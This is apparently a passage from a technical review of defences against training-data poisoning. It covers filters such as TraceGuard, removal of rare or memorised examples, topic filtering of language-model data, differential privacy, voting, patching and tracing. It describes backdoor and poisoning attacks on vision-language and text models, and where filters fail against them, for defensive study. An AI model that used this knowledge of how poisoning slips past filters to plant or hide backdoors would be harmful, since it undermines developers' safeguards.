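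### TraceGuard and 19 attacks on image-text data

*TraceGuard* filters pairs of images and text instead of labelled photographs. Developers use such pairs to train models that caption pictures or answer questions about them. The filter compares pairs with one another, checking whether similar pictures have similar texts, whether a phrase recurs across the collection, and whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit better with the texts of similar pictures. The reasoning is that a few hundred poisoned pairs can change a model only if they push it in the same direction, and that this shared push should leave traces even when each pair looks normal.

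The filter also chooses how much to remove. It builds five rankings of the pairs from these measurements and counts, for each pair, how many rankings place it in their top 10%. It then considers removing the top 1%, 2%, 5% and so on up to 70% of one ranking, and chooses the share p with the largest value of

p × (c − 2),

where c is the average count among the pairs it would remove minus the average among the rest. Suppose the top 5% have an average count of 4.5 and the rest 0.3. Then c is 4.2 and the value is 0.05 × 2.2 = 0.11. If the top 10% average 3.5 and the rest 0.2, the value is 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.13, so the filter prefers to remove 10%. In a last step it may replace this selection with a better-separated one, such as all pairs that contain a particular rare phrase.

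Across 19 attack configurations, TraceGuard removed on average 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. VDC, the competing filter that removed the largest share of the poison, uses a pretrained vision-language model to find texts that do not match their pictures. It removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. In three configurations, TraceGuard removed all the poison and no clean data. The most clean data it removed in any configuration was 16.2%.

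A filter can catch all the poison and still have low precision. In the test of an attack called BadCLIP++, the filter removed 5% of 100,000 pairs, including every poisoned one. The published rates imply that only about 300 pairs were poisoned, so the precision was about 6%.

After training on the filtered data, attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 configurations. The filter failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, where it removed 91% of the poison but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a follow-up run that removed only the poison the filter had found, the attack still worked 79% of the time. Removing all the poison reduced this to 1.6%. The few poisoned examples that remained were enough for the attack to work, the reverse of EPIC's case.

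The averages also depend on a choice that has nothing to do with the attacks. The filter compares pictures and texts with a pretrained encoder, a network that turns each into a list of numbers. *TraceGuard* repeats the filtering with four other encoders and leaves all other settings alone. Averaging its results over the 19 configurations gives these figures:

| Encoder | Mean poison recall | Mean clean removal rate |
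|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used in the main tests) | 98% | 5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% | 6% |
| CLIP RN50 | 67% | 5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% | 13% |
| SigLIP Base | 28% | 9% |

The filter missed far more poison with every alternative, and it never discarded noticeably less clean data. For one attack, Shadowcast, the filter caught all the poison with either of two encoders, but it discarded 7% of the clean data with one and 50% with the other. The 98% figure therefore applies to one filter with one encoder, and a developer who changed the encoder would have to test again.

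The amount of poison matters too. The researchers also rebuilt the datasets with different shares of poison. The filter found none of the BadCLIP++ poison at any of the four non-zero shares below 5%, although it removed 10% of the data each time. But it found all of it in the main test, where the share was even smaller, at about 0.3%. The surrounding clean data seem to affect the result as much as the amount of poison does.

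When a filter misses poison, it can remove harmless data instead. The researchers gave an attacker full knowledge of the filter and let it vary the wording of the poisoned texts. On one attack, the share of poison the filter caught fell from 100% to 13%. The filter still removed 10% of the data, so the share of clean data it removed rose from 5.3% to 9.9%.

### Controls for the number of examples removed

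A filter might weaken an attack just by shrinking the dataset. To test this, *TraceGuard* compares its filter with random removal of the same number of pairs. It also compares the filter with an "oracle" that uses the researchers' list of poisoned pairs to remove all the poison and nothing else. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| What was removed | BadCLIP++: attack success | BadCLIP++: clean accuracy | BadCLIP: attack success | BadCLIP: clean accuracy |
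|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.7% | 98.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| Random pairs | 88.8% | 95.5% | 57.5% | 58.2% |
| The filter's choice | 4.2% | 94.5% | 0.1% | 58.3% |
| All the poison, nothing else | 5.6% | 94.1% | 0.1% | 58.0% |

Random removal barely affected the BadCLIP++ attack and weakened BadCLIP only slightly, so the filter worked because of which pairs it removed. On BadCLIP, clean accuracy stayed at about 58% whether the researchers removed nothing, random pairs or the pairs the filter chose, so losing this much harmless data did not visibly lower the average score.

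The researchers also tested a version of the filter that always removed 5% of the data instead of choosing how much to remove. Across five attacks, this fixed cut left success rates of 59–100%, while the full method left at most 3.2%. In the BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav tests, the full method also removed 5%, but the fixed cut left success rates of 85% and 74%. It removed the wrong pairs because it lacked the last step, in which the filter revises its selection. The amount removed does matter when poison is plentiful. With 20% of the data poisoned, a 5% cut can remove at most a quarter of the poison, and the fixed cut left BadCLIP++ with a success rate of 98%, against 4% for the full method.

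Removing more of the dataset also discards more clean data. In one test where a quarter of the data was poisoned, the filter caught all the poison by removing half the dataset, including a third of the clean data.

Filtering reduced clean performance from 90% to 72% under the Shadowcast attack and from 88% to 75% under MP-Nav. The most surprising result was that clean performance fell even further, to about 70% under both attacks, when the oracle removed only poison and kept every harmless pair. Removing an equal number of random harmless pairs left it much higher, at 93% and 82%, so the loss of harmless pairs doesn't seem to explain the drop.

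False positives therefore cannot explain most of the drop. Neither can the amount of data lost, since the published rates imply that poison made up only about 0.6% of the MP-Nav data. *TraceGuard* concludes that removing the poison itself changes ordinary learning, but does not establish how. Perhaps the poisoned pairs, which look plausible, also taught the model something that improves its score on the clean test. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance. Still, a drop in accuracy after filtering does not by itself show that the filter removed too much clean data. A better comparison would be with a model trained on the original data, before the researchers added the poison.

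### Filtering data that contain no poison

Most developers who filter their data are probably not under attack at the time, so how much clean data a filter removes matters at least as much as what share of the poison it catches. *TraceGuard* is unusual in testing this. Its filter removed 5% of the validation set of COCO, another collection of captioned photographs, and 10% of COCO's training set, in addition to the 5% of CC3M mentioned earlier.

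If none of TraceGuard's candidate shares meets its requirements, the filter falls back on the smallest, 1%, so it always has something to remove. Its rules provide no reliable way to establish that the data are clean.

The researchers then mixed equal numbers of pairs from CC3M, the two parts of COCO and a fourth collection called CIRR. The filter removed 20% of this mixture, very unevenly:

| Source | Removed from the mixture | Share of the mixture before filtering | Share after filtering |
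|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% | 25% | 18% |
| CIRR | 25.8% | 25% | 23% |
| COCO, training part | 7.1% | 25% | 29% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.7% | 25% | 29% |

CC3M lost 5% when filtered alone and 41% when filtered as part of the mixture. The filter scores each pair by its relations to the rest of the collection, so ordinary data from one source can look suspicious beside data from another. COCO made up half of the mixture before filtering and 59% afterwards. Similarly, the street-sign company's filter might remove few photographs when run on each country separately, but many from one country when the company combines them. The overall figure of 20% would not show this.

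Combining several measurements did not stop the filter from removing clean pairs. It removed 43% of the clean CC3M pairs that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of its six measurements. A harmless pair can be unusual in several ways at once, so a filter based on agreement among measurements will flag such pairs too.

### What a test has to report

The disagreements between these experiments come largely from missing comparisons.

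| Work | Number removed | Removal precision | Run on poison-free data | Random removal of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Yes | Follows from the counts | No | Compares counts only |
| Yang and colleagues | Charts only | No | No | Compares gradients, not accuracy |
| *SAGE* | For four filters, but not in the backdoor tests | Yes | No | No |
| *TraceGuard* | Yes, as rates | Can be worked out for some attacks | Yes | Yes, for some attacks |

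A published test should report how many poisoned and harmless examples each filter removed. FLARE's results show that without these counts, readers can't tell how much data was lost when accuracy collapsed. The test should also report precision alongside the poisoned share of the data, because 50% precision is close to chance when 40% of a class is poisoned but excellent when the share is 1%.

Running the filter on poison-free data shows what a developer who was never attacked loses by using it. If the data come from several sources, the test should report the removal rate for each. Removing the same number of examples at random and training the same way separates the effect of the filter's choices from the effect of having less data. This comparison would have settled the puzzle about Deep k-NN. Researchers who have the list of poisoned examples can also do an oracle run, which removes exactly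 those examples. It takes one more round of training and helps them avoid blaming the filter for a drop in performance that it did not cause.

Even with these controls, average accuracy can hide worse performance on rare kinds of images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, and none of these papers reports accuracy separately for common and rare kinds of images.

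## Experiments that remove unusual data with no attacker present

When accuracy falls after a filter has removed planted poison, the cause may be the lost clean data, the lost poison or a change in the training procedure. If the data never contained poison and researchers keep the training procedure the same, any loss of quality comes from filtering alone. TraceGuard's poison-free test counted the clean examples that a filter discarded. In this section's experiments, researchers train models without the discarded examples and measure how their removal affects model quality.

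Most of these filters were designed for purposes other than stopping poisoning. One experiment removed images that a model had to memorise, which is fairly close to what an anomaly filter does. Others removed text because it was badly written, abusive or about a dangerous subject, and such text need not be unusual. The results show how much data a model can lose without visible harm, but they can't be used to work out how much a particular poisoning filter would harm a model.

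### Removing the images a model memorised

Feldman's theory implies that accurate models need to memorise rare examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested this on real images. Feldman's definition of memorisation compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. Doing this for each of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each comparison needs many repetitions to average out random variation.

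They found a method that needs less computation. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each model a random 70% of the images. About 2,800 of the models therefore trained on any given image and about 1,200 did not. The image's memorisation score is the share of the 2,800 that label it correctly minus the share of the 1,200 that do.

If 95% of the models trained with a certain picture of a bee label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.75. The same 4,000 models provide a score for every image in the set. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were odd, ambiguous or mislabelled.

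On ImageNet, where they trained 2,000 models, about 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included the mislabelled ones. Memorisation mattered much less on handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples per class.

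The loss on ImageNet was smaller than the theory might suggest. It was about 0.11/n per discarded image, where n is the size of the training set, compared with 0.47/n in Feldman's Zipf example. Many of the memorised images were probably either useless or so similar to others that removing them made little difference.

Feldman and Zhang removed less data, but accuracy fell more relative to the amount removed. They looked for pairs in which one memorised training image made models much more likely to classify one particular test image correctly. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving at most 2% of the training images. Training without those images lowered accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72% to 45%. On the other 91% of the test set, it fell by about 0.2 points.

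The experiment exaggerates what a filter would do by accident, because the researchers chose the training images for their effect on this test set. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicates, and the pairs with the strongest effects were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the effects were weaker, and most of those pairs were different pictures that looked alike. In 774 of the 888 cases, only one training image had a large effect on the test image, so the training set had no obvious substitute for it.

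Feldman and Zhang also trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random parts of the data. Only 38 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. The full network had already learned to represent the unusual images much like the rest of their class. A spectral or clustering filter that uses a network trained on the suspect data may therefore keep some rare images whose pixels make them look like outliers. This would not apply to a filter that uses a network trained on other data, as the SAGE filter does.

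### Dropping easy examples and dropping hard ones

Data pruning means shrinking a training set, usually to save computing. Developers who prune by difficulty can remove either the easiest or the hardest examples. Feldman and Zhang cite an experiment by Toneva and colleagues, who tracked when a network "forgets" an example, meaning that it classifies the example correctly at first and wrongly later in training. Examples that the network never forgot tended to add little to its accuracy. A developer who wants a smaller dataset can therefore start by removing these easy examples, whereas an anomaly filter keeps them and removes the hard ones.

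Dropping hard examples can help or hurt, depending largely on why they are hard. A model can learn from a correctly labelled stop sign half covered in snow, but a clear stop sign labelled "speed limit" is hard only because the label is wrong. If each correct hard example adds as much accuracy as each wrong one takes away, dropping the whole group helps only when more than half of its labels are wrong. Feldman and Zhang describe memorisation as suited to data with a long tail and mostly correct labels. On such data, dropping the hardest examples removes more useful examples than errors. Doing the same to a carelessly labelled dataset could improve it.

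The removal experiments do not break down losses by class, so they do not directly test Feldman and Zhang's expectation that under-represented groups lose most. Removing the same percentage of examples from every class would not settle the question either, because each class has its own rare members.

### Quality and toxicity filters for language models

Developers of language models filter far more data than developers of image classifiers, mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models on two large text collections after applying quality and toxicity filters at various thresholds. The quality filters improved performance significantly even though they removed more than 10% of the data. The same research found that removing data usually lowers performance, so the quality filters apparently removed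 text that was worth less than the training time it took up.

Models trained on data heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text written by others, which a moderation tool needs to do. Their general performance also suffered.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether some toxic text could make a model easier to correct after training. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The clean data came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and the toxic data from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean data the same in every version and varied the toxic share of the mixture from 0% to 25%, in steps of 5 percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens.

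They then tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. They used a prompt that asked for respectful answers. They also tried steering, which finds a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the model away from toxicity as it writes. Other models were trained further with either supervised fine-tuning, which uses examples of good answers, or direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. An automatic scorer rated the output's toxicity from 0 to 100. Each table cell gives that rating followed by the model's loss on ordinary web text, and lower is better for both.

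| Correction after training | Clean data only | With 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 2.60 | 49.5 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 2.62 | 29.1 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 2.63 | 16.3 / 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.88 | 2.6 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 2.68 | 37.6 / 2.71 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 / 2.71 | 27.5 / 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean-data model, but after every correction it was less toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean-data model with strong steering and did better on ordinary text. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which lets the correction target toxicity without disturbing much else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations recognised toxic text more accurately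 when the model had trained on 4chan.

With steering, toxicity was lowest when the mixture contained 10% toxic data. It rose above that amount but stayed below the level of the model trained on clean data. The best amount could be quite different for a larger model or another kind of text. Strong steering also did more damage to the model trained with toxic data, raising its loss on ordinary text to 3.23.

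Average scores on eight standard tests of general ability stayed between 51% and 52% at every share of toxic data. Among models trained on equal numbers of tokens, accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% with no toxic data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. These differences are small, and Li and colleagues trained only two models per mixture, so the experiment gives little reason to think that removing toxic text makes a model less knowledgeable. It gives stronger evidence that a filter can remove the examples a developer later needs to correct the model.

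### Removing a dangerous subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a narrower kind of text from much larger training sets. They wanted to release models without knowledge related to biological weapons, which users could not easily restore by modifying the models. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and question-and-answer text.

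The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the 6,178 technical terms on a blocklist. It discarded 8.42% of the web documents, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. A gentler filter ran the flagged documents through a trained text classifier and removed only those the classifier also flagged. The researchers tried both filters in both phases. In the table, the biology score is accuracy on questions that test knowledge related to biological threats, where guessing gives 25%. LAMBADA tests whether the model can predict the last word of a passage, and the average covers MMLU, LAMBADA and two tests of everyday reasoning.

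| Filter on web documents | Filter on final mixture | Biology score | MMLU | LAMBADA | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 44.9% | 47.1% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 24.4% | 43.2% | 47.3% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 26.8% | 44.8% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 25.7% | 43.9% | 51.8% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 25.2% | 43.2% | 48.9% | 56.2% |

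Every filter reduced the biology score to about the level of guessing. General ability stayed close to that of the unfiltered model, falling half a point under the strictest filter and rising under the others. The gains deserve some caution because, in the best case, nearly all of the improvement came from LAMBADA, one of the four tests. The MMLU score fell by 1.7 points under the strictest filter, but part of that drop may reflect the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, since MMLU includes questions on virology and other biology.

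The general scores held up even though, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, the filters probably had high false-positive rates. Even the gentler filter removed a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software code. A third version, which set the classifier's threshold much higher, discarded only 0.94% of the web documents. If the classifier was right about every document at that setting, only about one in nine of the documents the blocklist removed was on the target subject.

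One reason the mistakes did so little visible harm is that the web contains many other articles about oil prices and basketball. Another is that the researchers made up for the lost volume by training the filtered models on slightly more than one pass through the remaining data, so that every model processed 550 billion tokens. With the gentler filter, they also replaced discarded documents in the final mixture with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text similar. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing particular documents, but not the effect of training on fewer tokens. The researchers warn that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard tests do not cover.

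Li and colleagues found toxic text useful for later correction, while O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text with little apparent harm to the model. The latter suggest that the results differ because toxicity is a tendency, while biology is knowledge. A model can pick up a rude tone from many sources and needs no precise facts to be rude, so removing toxic text does not reliably prevent toxicity. Detailed scientific facts, however, come from a small part of the data, and a model that never trains on them cannot easily reconstruct them. This explanation fits both experiments but is still a hypothesis.

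The same reasoning applies to a filter that removes rare data by accident. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to know nothing about a small subject, and removing most of the text about it was enough. A poisoning filter that removed most of the text about a rare disease because it looked unusual would probably make a model equally ignorant of that disease. The loss would not show up in the general average, which barely changed when the researchers removed text on purpose.

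### Filtering single words instead of whole documents

Document filters discard the whole document when one passage triggers them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted models to learn biology but little medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

A small classifier judged each token in context, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers either kept the medical tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. Both methods left the rest of the document available for training.

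To compare the methods, they set their token and document filters to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million parameters at each setting. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in biology, even though the token classifier scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the document classifier scored 0.94. The classifiers were tested on different labels, so the scores are not strictly comparable. But a coarse filter can evidently do more harm even when its classifier rarely errs, because a document that contains medical advice may also contain several pages of ordinary biology.

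The largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computing to reach the same loss on medical text when medical tokens were replaced in their training data, and about 30 times as much with document filtering. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects, except that token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to the filter's boundary.

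Stricter thresholds removed more tokens and lowered performance generally, including on text unrelated to medicine. The decline was smaller in larger models, and Rathi and Radford think this is because larger models can learn a subject from fewer examples. That helps with a subject such as biology, which still has plenty of text after filtering, but it cannot help with a fact whose only source has been removed.

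They also tested whether filtering makes a model harder to correct, the problem that Li and colleagues identified for toxicity. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered models, which were trained with medical tokens replaced, refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered models only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. Consistent with this, models trained on filtered data struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so they could not easily learn to refuse questions about only one of them.

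Token filtering could let a defender against poisoning delete a suspicious phrase and keep the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford knew which subject they wanted to remove, so they could train a classifier to find it. But a defender who does not know the attacker's trigger has no labels for training such a classifier, and a filter that deleted every unusual phrase would also remove names, technical terms and quotations in rare languages.

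### Averaging updates from many parties

Unusual data can also lose its influence without anyone deleting an example. In federated learning, many parties train a shared model by sending proposed changes, called updates, to a central server, which averages them. To resist attackers, the server may use an outlier-resistant average, such as the median. Suppose ten honest towns train a street-sign model, and only one has snow. The snowy town proposes changing one of the model's internal numbers by 10, and the others propose 0. The ordinary average is 1, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing from the snow. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observe that most defences of this kind assume all parties have identical data. They propose bucketing, which averages the updates in small groups before the server applies its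 outlier-resistant average. In the example, pairing the towns gives group averages of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5, and the median is still 0. Larger groups might help, but *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that, in the worst case, no group size is guaranteed to reduce the differences between updates, even with no attacker. Grouping can also multiply the attackers' share of the updates by the group size, because each attacker can spoil a different group. Protecting the snowy town this way may therefore weaken the server's defence against poisoning.

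### What makes a removal costly

A broad filtering criterion can do little damage if the model can learn the same things from the remaining data. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* discarded text on many unrelated subjects, yet general scores hardly changed. The damage from medical filtering appeared first in biology, where mistakes removed more text from a subject that was already losing some of its sources. An anomaly filter is especially broad because it can remove the least typical examples of every subject.

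The rarity of the discarded examples seems to matter more than their number. In CIFAR-100, at most 2% of the images accounted for most of the correct answers that were lost, while removing a random 32% of ImageNet lowered average accuracy by about the same amount. The two datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the overall removal rate is clearly a poor measure of harm.

The amount of remaining data determines whether a developer can make up the loss. After the strictest filter, O'Brien and colleagues still had about 375 million web documents and could repeat some of them. The street-sign company, which has 10,000 photographs, can also repeat those that remain, but repeating common signs will not teach the model a sign that the filter removed.

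The company can measure how much accuracy it loses by filtering if it trains one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, with the same procedure and number of training steps. An ordinary test set would contain too few rare signs to show the loss. If a rare sign makes up one in 10,000 signs on the road, a random test set of 10,000 photographs contains about one of them, and complete failure on that sign lowers accuracy by only 0.01 points. In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 tests, accuracy varied by about 0.3 points between training runs on identical data. The company would do better to collect two new photographs of each of its 500 rare kinds of sign and score these 1,000 photographs separately. Two photographs are too few to judge any one kind, but a fall from 80% to 70% across the whole group would be far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of photographs.

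## Experiments on robust training, tracing and repair

A developer who does not want to discard training data can train in a way that poison cannot easily influence, or wait for a fault and remove its cause. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping and colleagues warn that any defence lowers accuracy. Filters leave fewer examples to train on, robust training departs from settings tuned for accuracy, and repairs to a finished model may remove parts it needs. The loss varies greatly, and some of these methods reduce the influence of the same rare examples that filters discard.

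### Training on simulated poison

The method that Geiping and colleagues propose exposes the model to simulated attacks throughout training. At each training step, the defender takes a small batch of images and does three things:

- uses about three-quarters of the batch as stand-ins for poison and the rest as the attacker's targets;
- picks a wrong label for the targets and faintly alters the stand-ins so that they push the model towards it;
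- trains on the whole batch with the original labels.

The model thus learns to classify the targets correctly despite training on images altered to make it misclassify them. The defender needs no trusted data and does not have to find any real poison, but must decide how large an alteration to prepare for.

Gradient matching, the clean-label attack from *Witches' Brew*, succeeded in 90% of 20 trials without this defence and in none with it, even though the attacker knew about the defence. Training against simulated gradient matching alone also protected against other attacks. The success rate of MetaPoison, another targeted attack, fell from 70% to 10%.

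The table compares the method, filters and differential privacy on CIFAR-10. The next part explains differential privacy. In the Bullseye Polytope test, 1% of the images were poisoned and the developer retrained only the last layer of an existing network. In the logo test, the trigger was a web browser's logo, pasted onto 5% of the training images. The filters were given the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. Each cell gives attack success, clean accuracy and running time.

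| Defence | Bullseye Polytope | Logo backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 92.0% / 8 min | 80% / 91.7% / 17 min |
| Spectral filter | 0% / 92.1% / 9 min | 84% / 77.4% / 23 min |
| Activation clustering | 0% / 91.3% / 7 min | 87% / 80.4% / 29 min |
| Deep k-NN | 75% / 91.9% / 209 min | 77% / 91.0% / 166 min |
| Differential privacy | 85% / 69.8% / 8 min | 94% / 69.2% / 18 min |
| Simulated poison | 10% / 88.6% / 40 min | 26% / 91.2% / 17 min |

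Against Bullseye Polytope, the spectral and clustering filters did better than simulated poison. They stopped the attack with almost no added training time or loss of accuracy, while simulated poison took five times as long as ordinary training and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Against the logo, the same two filters lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points and did not weaken the attack. The spectral filter probably discarded most of the dataset, because the rule published by Tran and colleagues removes 3,750 of the 5,000 images in every class when the bound is set at 2,500 poisoned images.

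To simulate the logo attack, the defender only had to paste a patch from one training image onto another, which took no extra time and lowered accuracy by half a point. When the defender pasted small patches of random noise instead, the success rate of a noise trigger fell from 70% to 30%, but that of the logo fell only from 80% to 66%. Searching for the most harmful patch at every step took six hours and left the logo attack as strong as before. This defence keeps all the training data, but the defender still has to guess roughly what the attack will look like.

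### Limiting the influence of any few examples

Differential privacy avoids that guess by limiting the effect of every example, whatever it contains. In its simplest form, a training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

Now let S be the set of models that do what the attacker wants. Adding k poisoned examples one at a time applies the inequality k times, so

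(chance of success with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) × (chance without them).

If ε is 0.1 and the model would make the mistake the attacker wants 1% of the time without poisoning, ten poisoned examples can raise this to at most 2.7%. With 50, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller ε protects against more poisoned examples but requires more noise.

Developers usually apply differential privacy by capping each example's contribution to a training step and adding random noise. In the Bullseye Polytope test, attack success stayed at 100% under the two weaker noise settings. The strongest setting, shown in the table, reduced it only to 85% and lowered accuracy by 22 points. Differential privacy did somewhat better against a backdoor with a noise trigger, reducing attack success from 70% to 50%, but accuracy was again only 69%.

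Majority voting among models trained on separate parts of the data, a method that Geiping and colleagues credit to Levine and Feizi, offers a guarantee of another kind. Suppose a fixed rule assigns each example to a part from its content alone, so that adding one example does not move the others. The certificate then takes three steps:

1. Each example that the attacker adds or removes affects one part, and so at most one vote.
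2. A changed vote takes at most one vote from the leading answer and gives at most one to its rival, so it reduces the lead by at most two.
3. If the leading answer has a votes and its nearest rival has b, then m poisoned examples cannot change the result as long as 2m < a − b.

Editing an example counts as removing one and adding another, so it may change two votes.

Suppose the street-sign company divides its 10,000 photographs among 50 models, and 35 of them classify one sign as "stop" while 15 classify it as "speed limit". The lead is 20 votes, so nine added photographs cannot change the result, whatever they show. To guarantee a result against the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a developer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, and therefore more than 500 models. Training 50 small models on 200 photographs each takes roughly as much computing as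 training one on all 10,000. But the company has to run all 50 models for every answer, and each is trained on very little data.

Voting and differential privacy delete no training data, but their guarantees limit the influence of honest examples as well as poisoned ones. If no nine photographs can change an answer, nine honest photographs of a rare sign cannot correct a wrong one. With 50 models, the only photograph of a rare sign reaches one model, and the other 49 can outvote that model. If a private model with an ε of 0.1 would read a sign correctly 20% of the time, adding one honest photograph can raise that to at most about 22%. These methods therefore limit the benefit of the single examples that matter most in Feldman's theory. A better voting rule would not avoid this, because the guarantee itself requires that a few examples have little effect.

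### Altering suspicious examples

A developer can also keep a suspicious example but reduce its effect. The simplest way is down-weighting, which multiplies the example's loss by a number between 0 and 1 during training. With a weight of 0.2, ten poisoned photographs initially have about as much influence as two at full weight. A rare clean photograph with the same suspicion score also loses four-fifths of its influence. An inaccurate score therefore does less damage than it would if the developer deleted the photograph, but the damage still falls on the same kinds of data.

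Another way is to overwrite the part of the example that may carry the trigger. Severi, Boboila and colleagues tested this in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, using a system that detects botnets, which are networks of computers under a criminal's control. The system classifies 30-second records of network traffic as harmless or malicious. The attacker plants a trigger in a few harmless records so that malicious traffic with the same trigger later passes as harmless.

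The usual filters did no better here than removing records at random. The 714 poisoned records made up 0.5% of the data, and about five of the 1,000 records that the spectral filter removed were poisoned.

Severi and colleagues assume that an effective trigger uses the features that most influence the model's decisions. Their defence selects four of about 1,100 features and groups the harmless records by their values on these four. It then trains a model on the largest group together with the malicious records, adds the groups that this model predicts best, and retrains. When it has added 80% of the groups, it treats the rest as suspicious. The defender can delete the suspicious records or "patch" them by replacing the values of their most important features with values from trusted groups.

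The table gives results for a model built from decision trees, with F1 measuring how well it detects malicious traffic.

| Poisoned share | Attack success, no defence | After deletion: attack success / F1 | After patching: attack success / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51% | 0% / 85.9% | 0% / 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 86% | 6% / 94.8% | 11% / 93.2% |
| 1% | 88% | 0.2% / 95.4% | 10% / 93.4% |
| 2% | 86% | 0% / 87.1% | 9% / 92.6% |
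| 5% | 80% | 0% / 96.5% | 11% / 95.3% |

Severi and colleagues conclude that patching generally preserves performance better than deletion. Its F1 was about one point higher on average, but deletion gave a higher F1 at three of the five levels. The clearer benefit is that patching avoided the worst results, with F1 never falling below 90%. But after patching, the attack still succeeded about 10% of the time at four of the five levels. A stealthier trigger was harder to isolate, and 31–65% of its poison ended up in the trusted groups.

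Images have no short list of features to overwrite. Van, Carey and Wu (2023), in *HINT*, instead add faint noise to the training images that most affect the model. They measure this effect with an influence function, which estimates how the loss on a trusted set V would change if one training example z had slightly more weight:

influence(z) = −∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, ∇L(V) is the gradient of the average loss on the trusted set, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current model. A positive value means that more weight on z would raise the loss on trusted images. A per-pixel version of the formula shows how to change each pixel to lower the loss.

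With no poison in the data, this training lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by 0.22 points and slightly improved it on CIFAR-10. In Van and colleagues' tests against a mixture of indiscriminate attacks, EPIC, which drops isolated examples during training, was the least accurate of the four defences. Their tests of targeted attacks used only five trials each, so small differences between defences could be due to chance. This training method also depends on 1,000 trusted images. A random set of that size would contain few rare street signs, so the noise could improve the model on common signs regardless of how it affects rare ones.

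### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

After the driver's report of the misread stop sign, the company's engineers have to find which training photographs caused the mistake.

Poison Forensics, by Shan and colleagues, traces a model's wrong answer to suspect training examples by elimination. According to *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), the method groups training examples by their effect on the model and approximately removes the effect of one group at a time. If the wrong answer does not change, the method clears that group as harmless. It repeats this until it can clear no more examples, and the remaining ones are the suspects.

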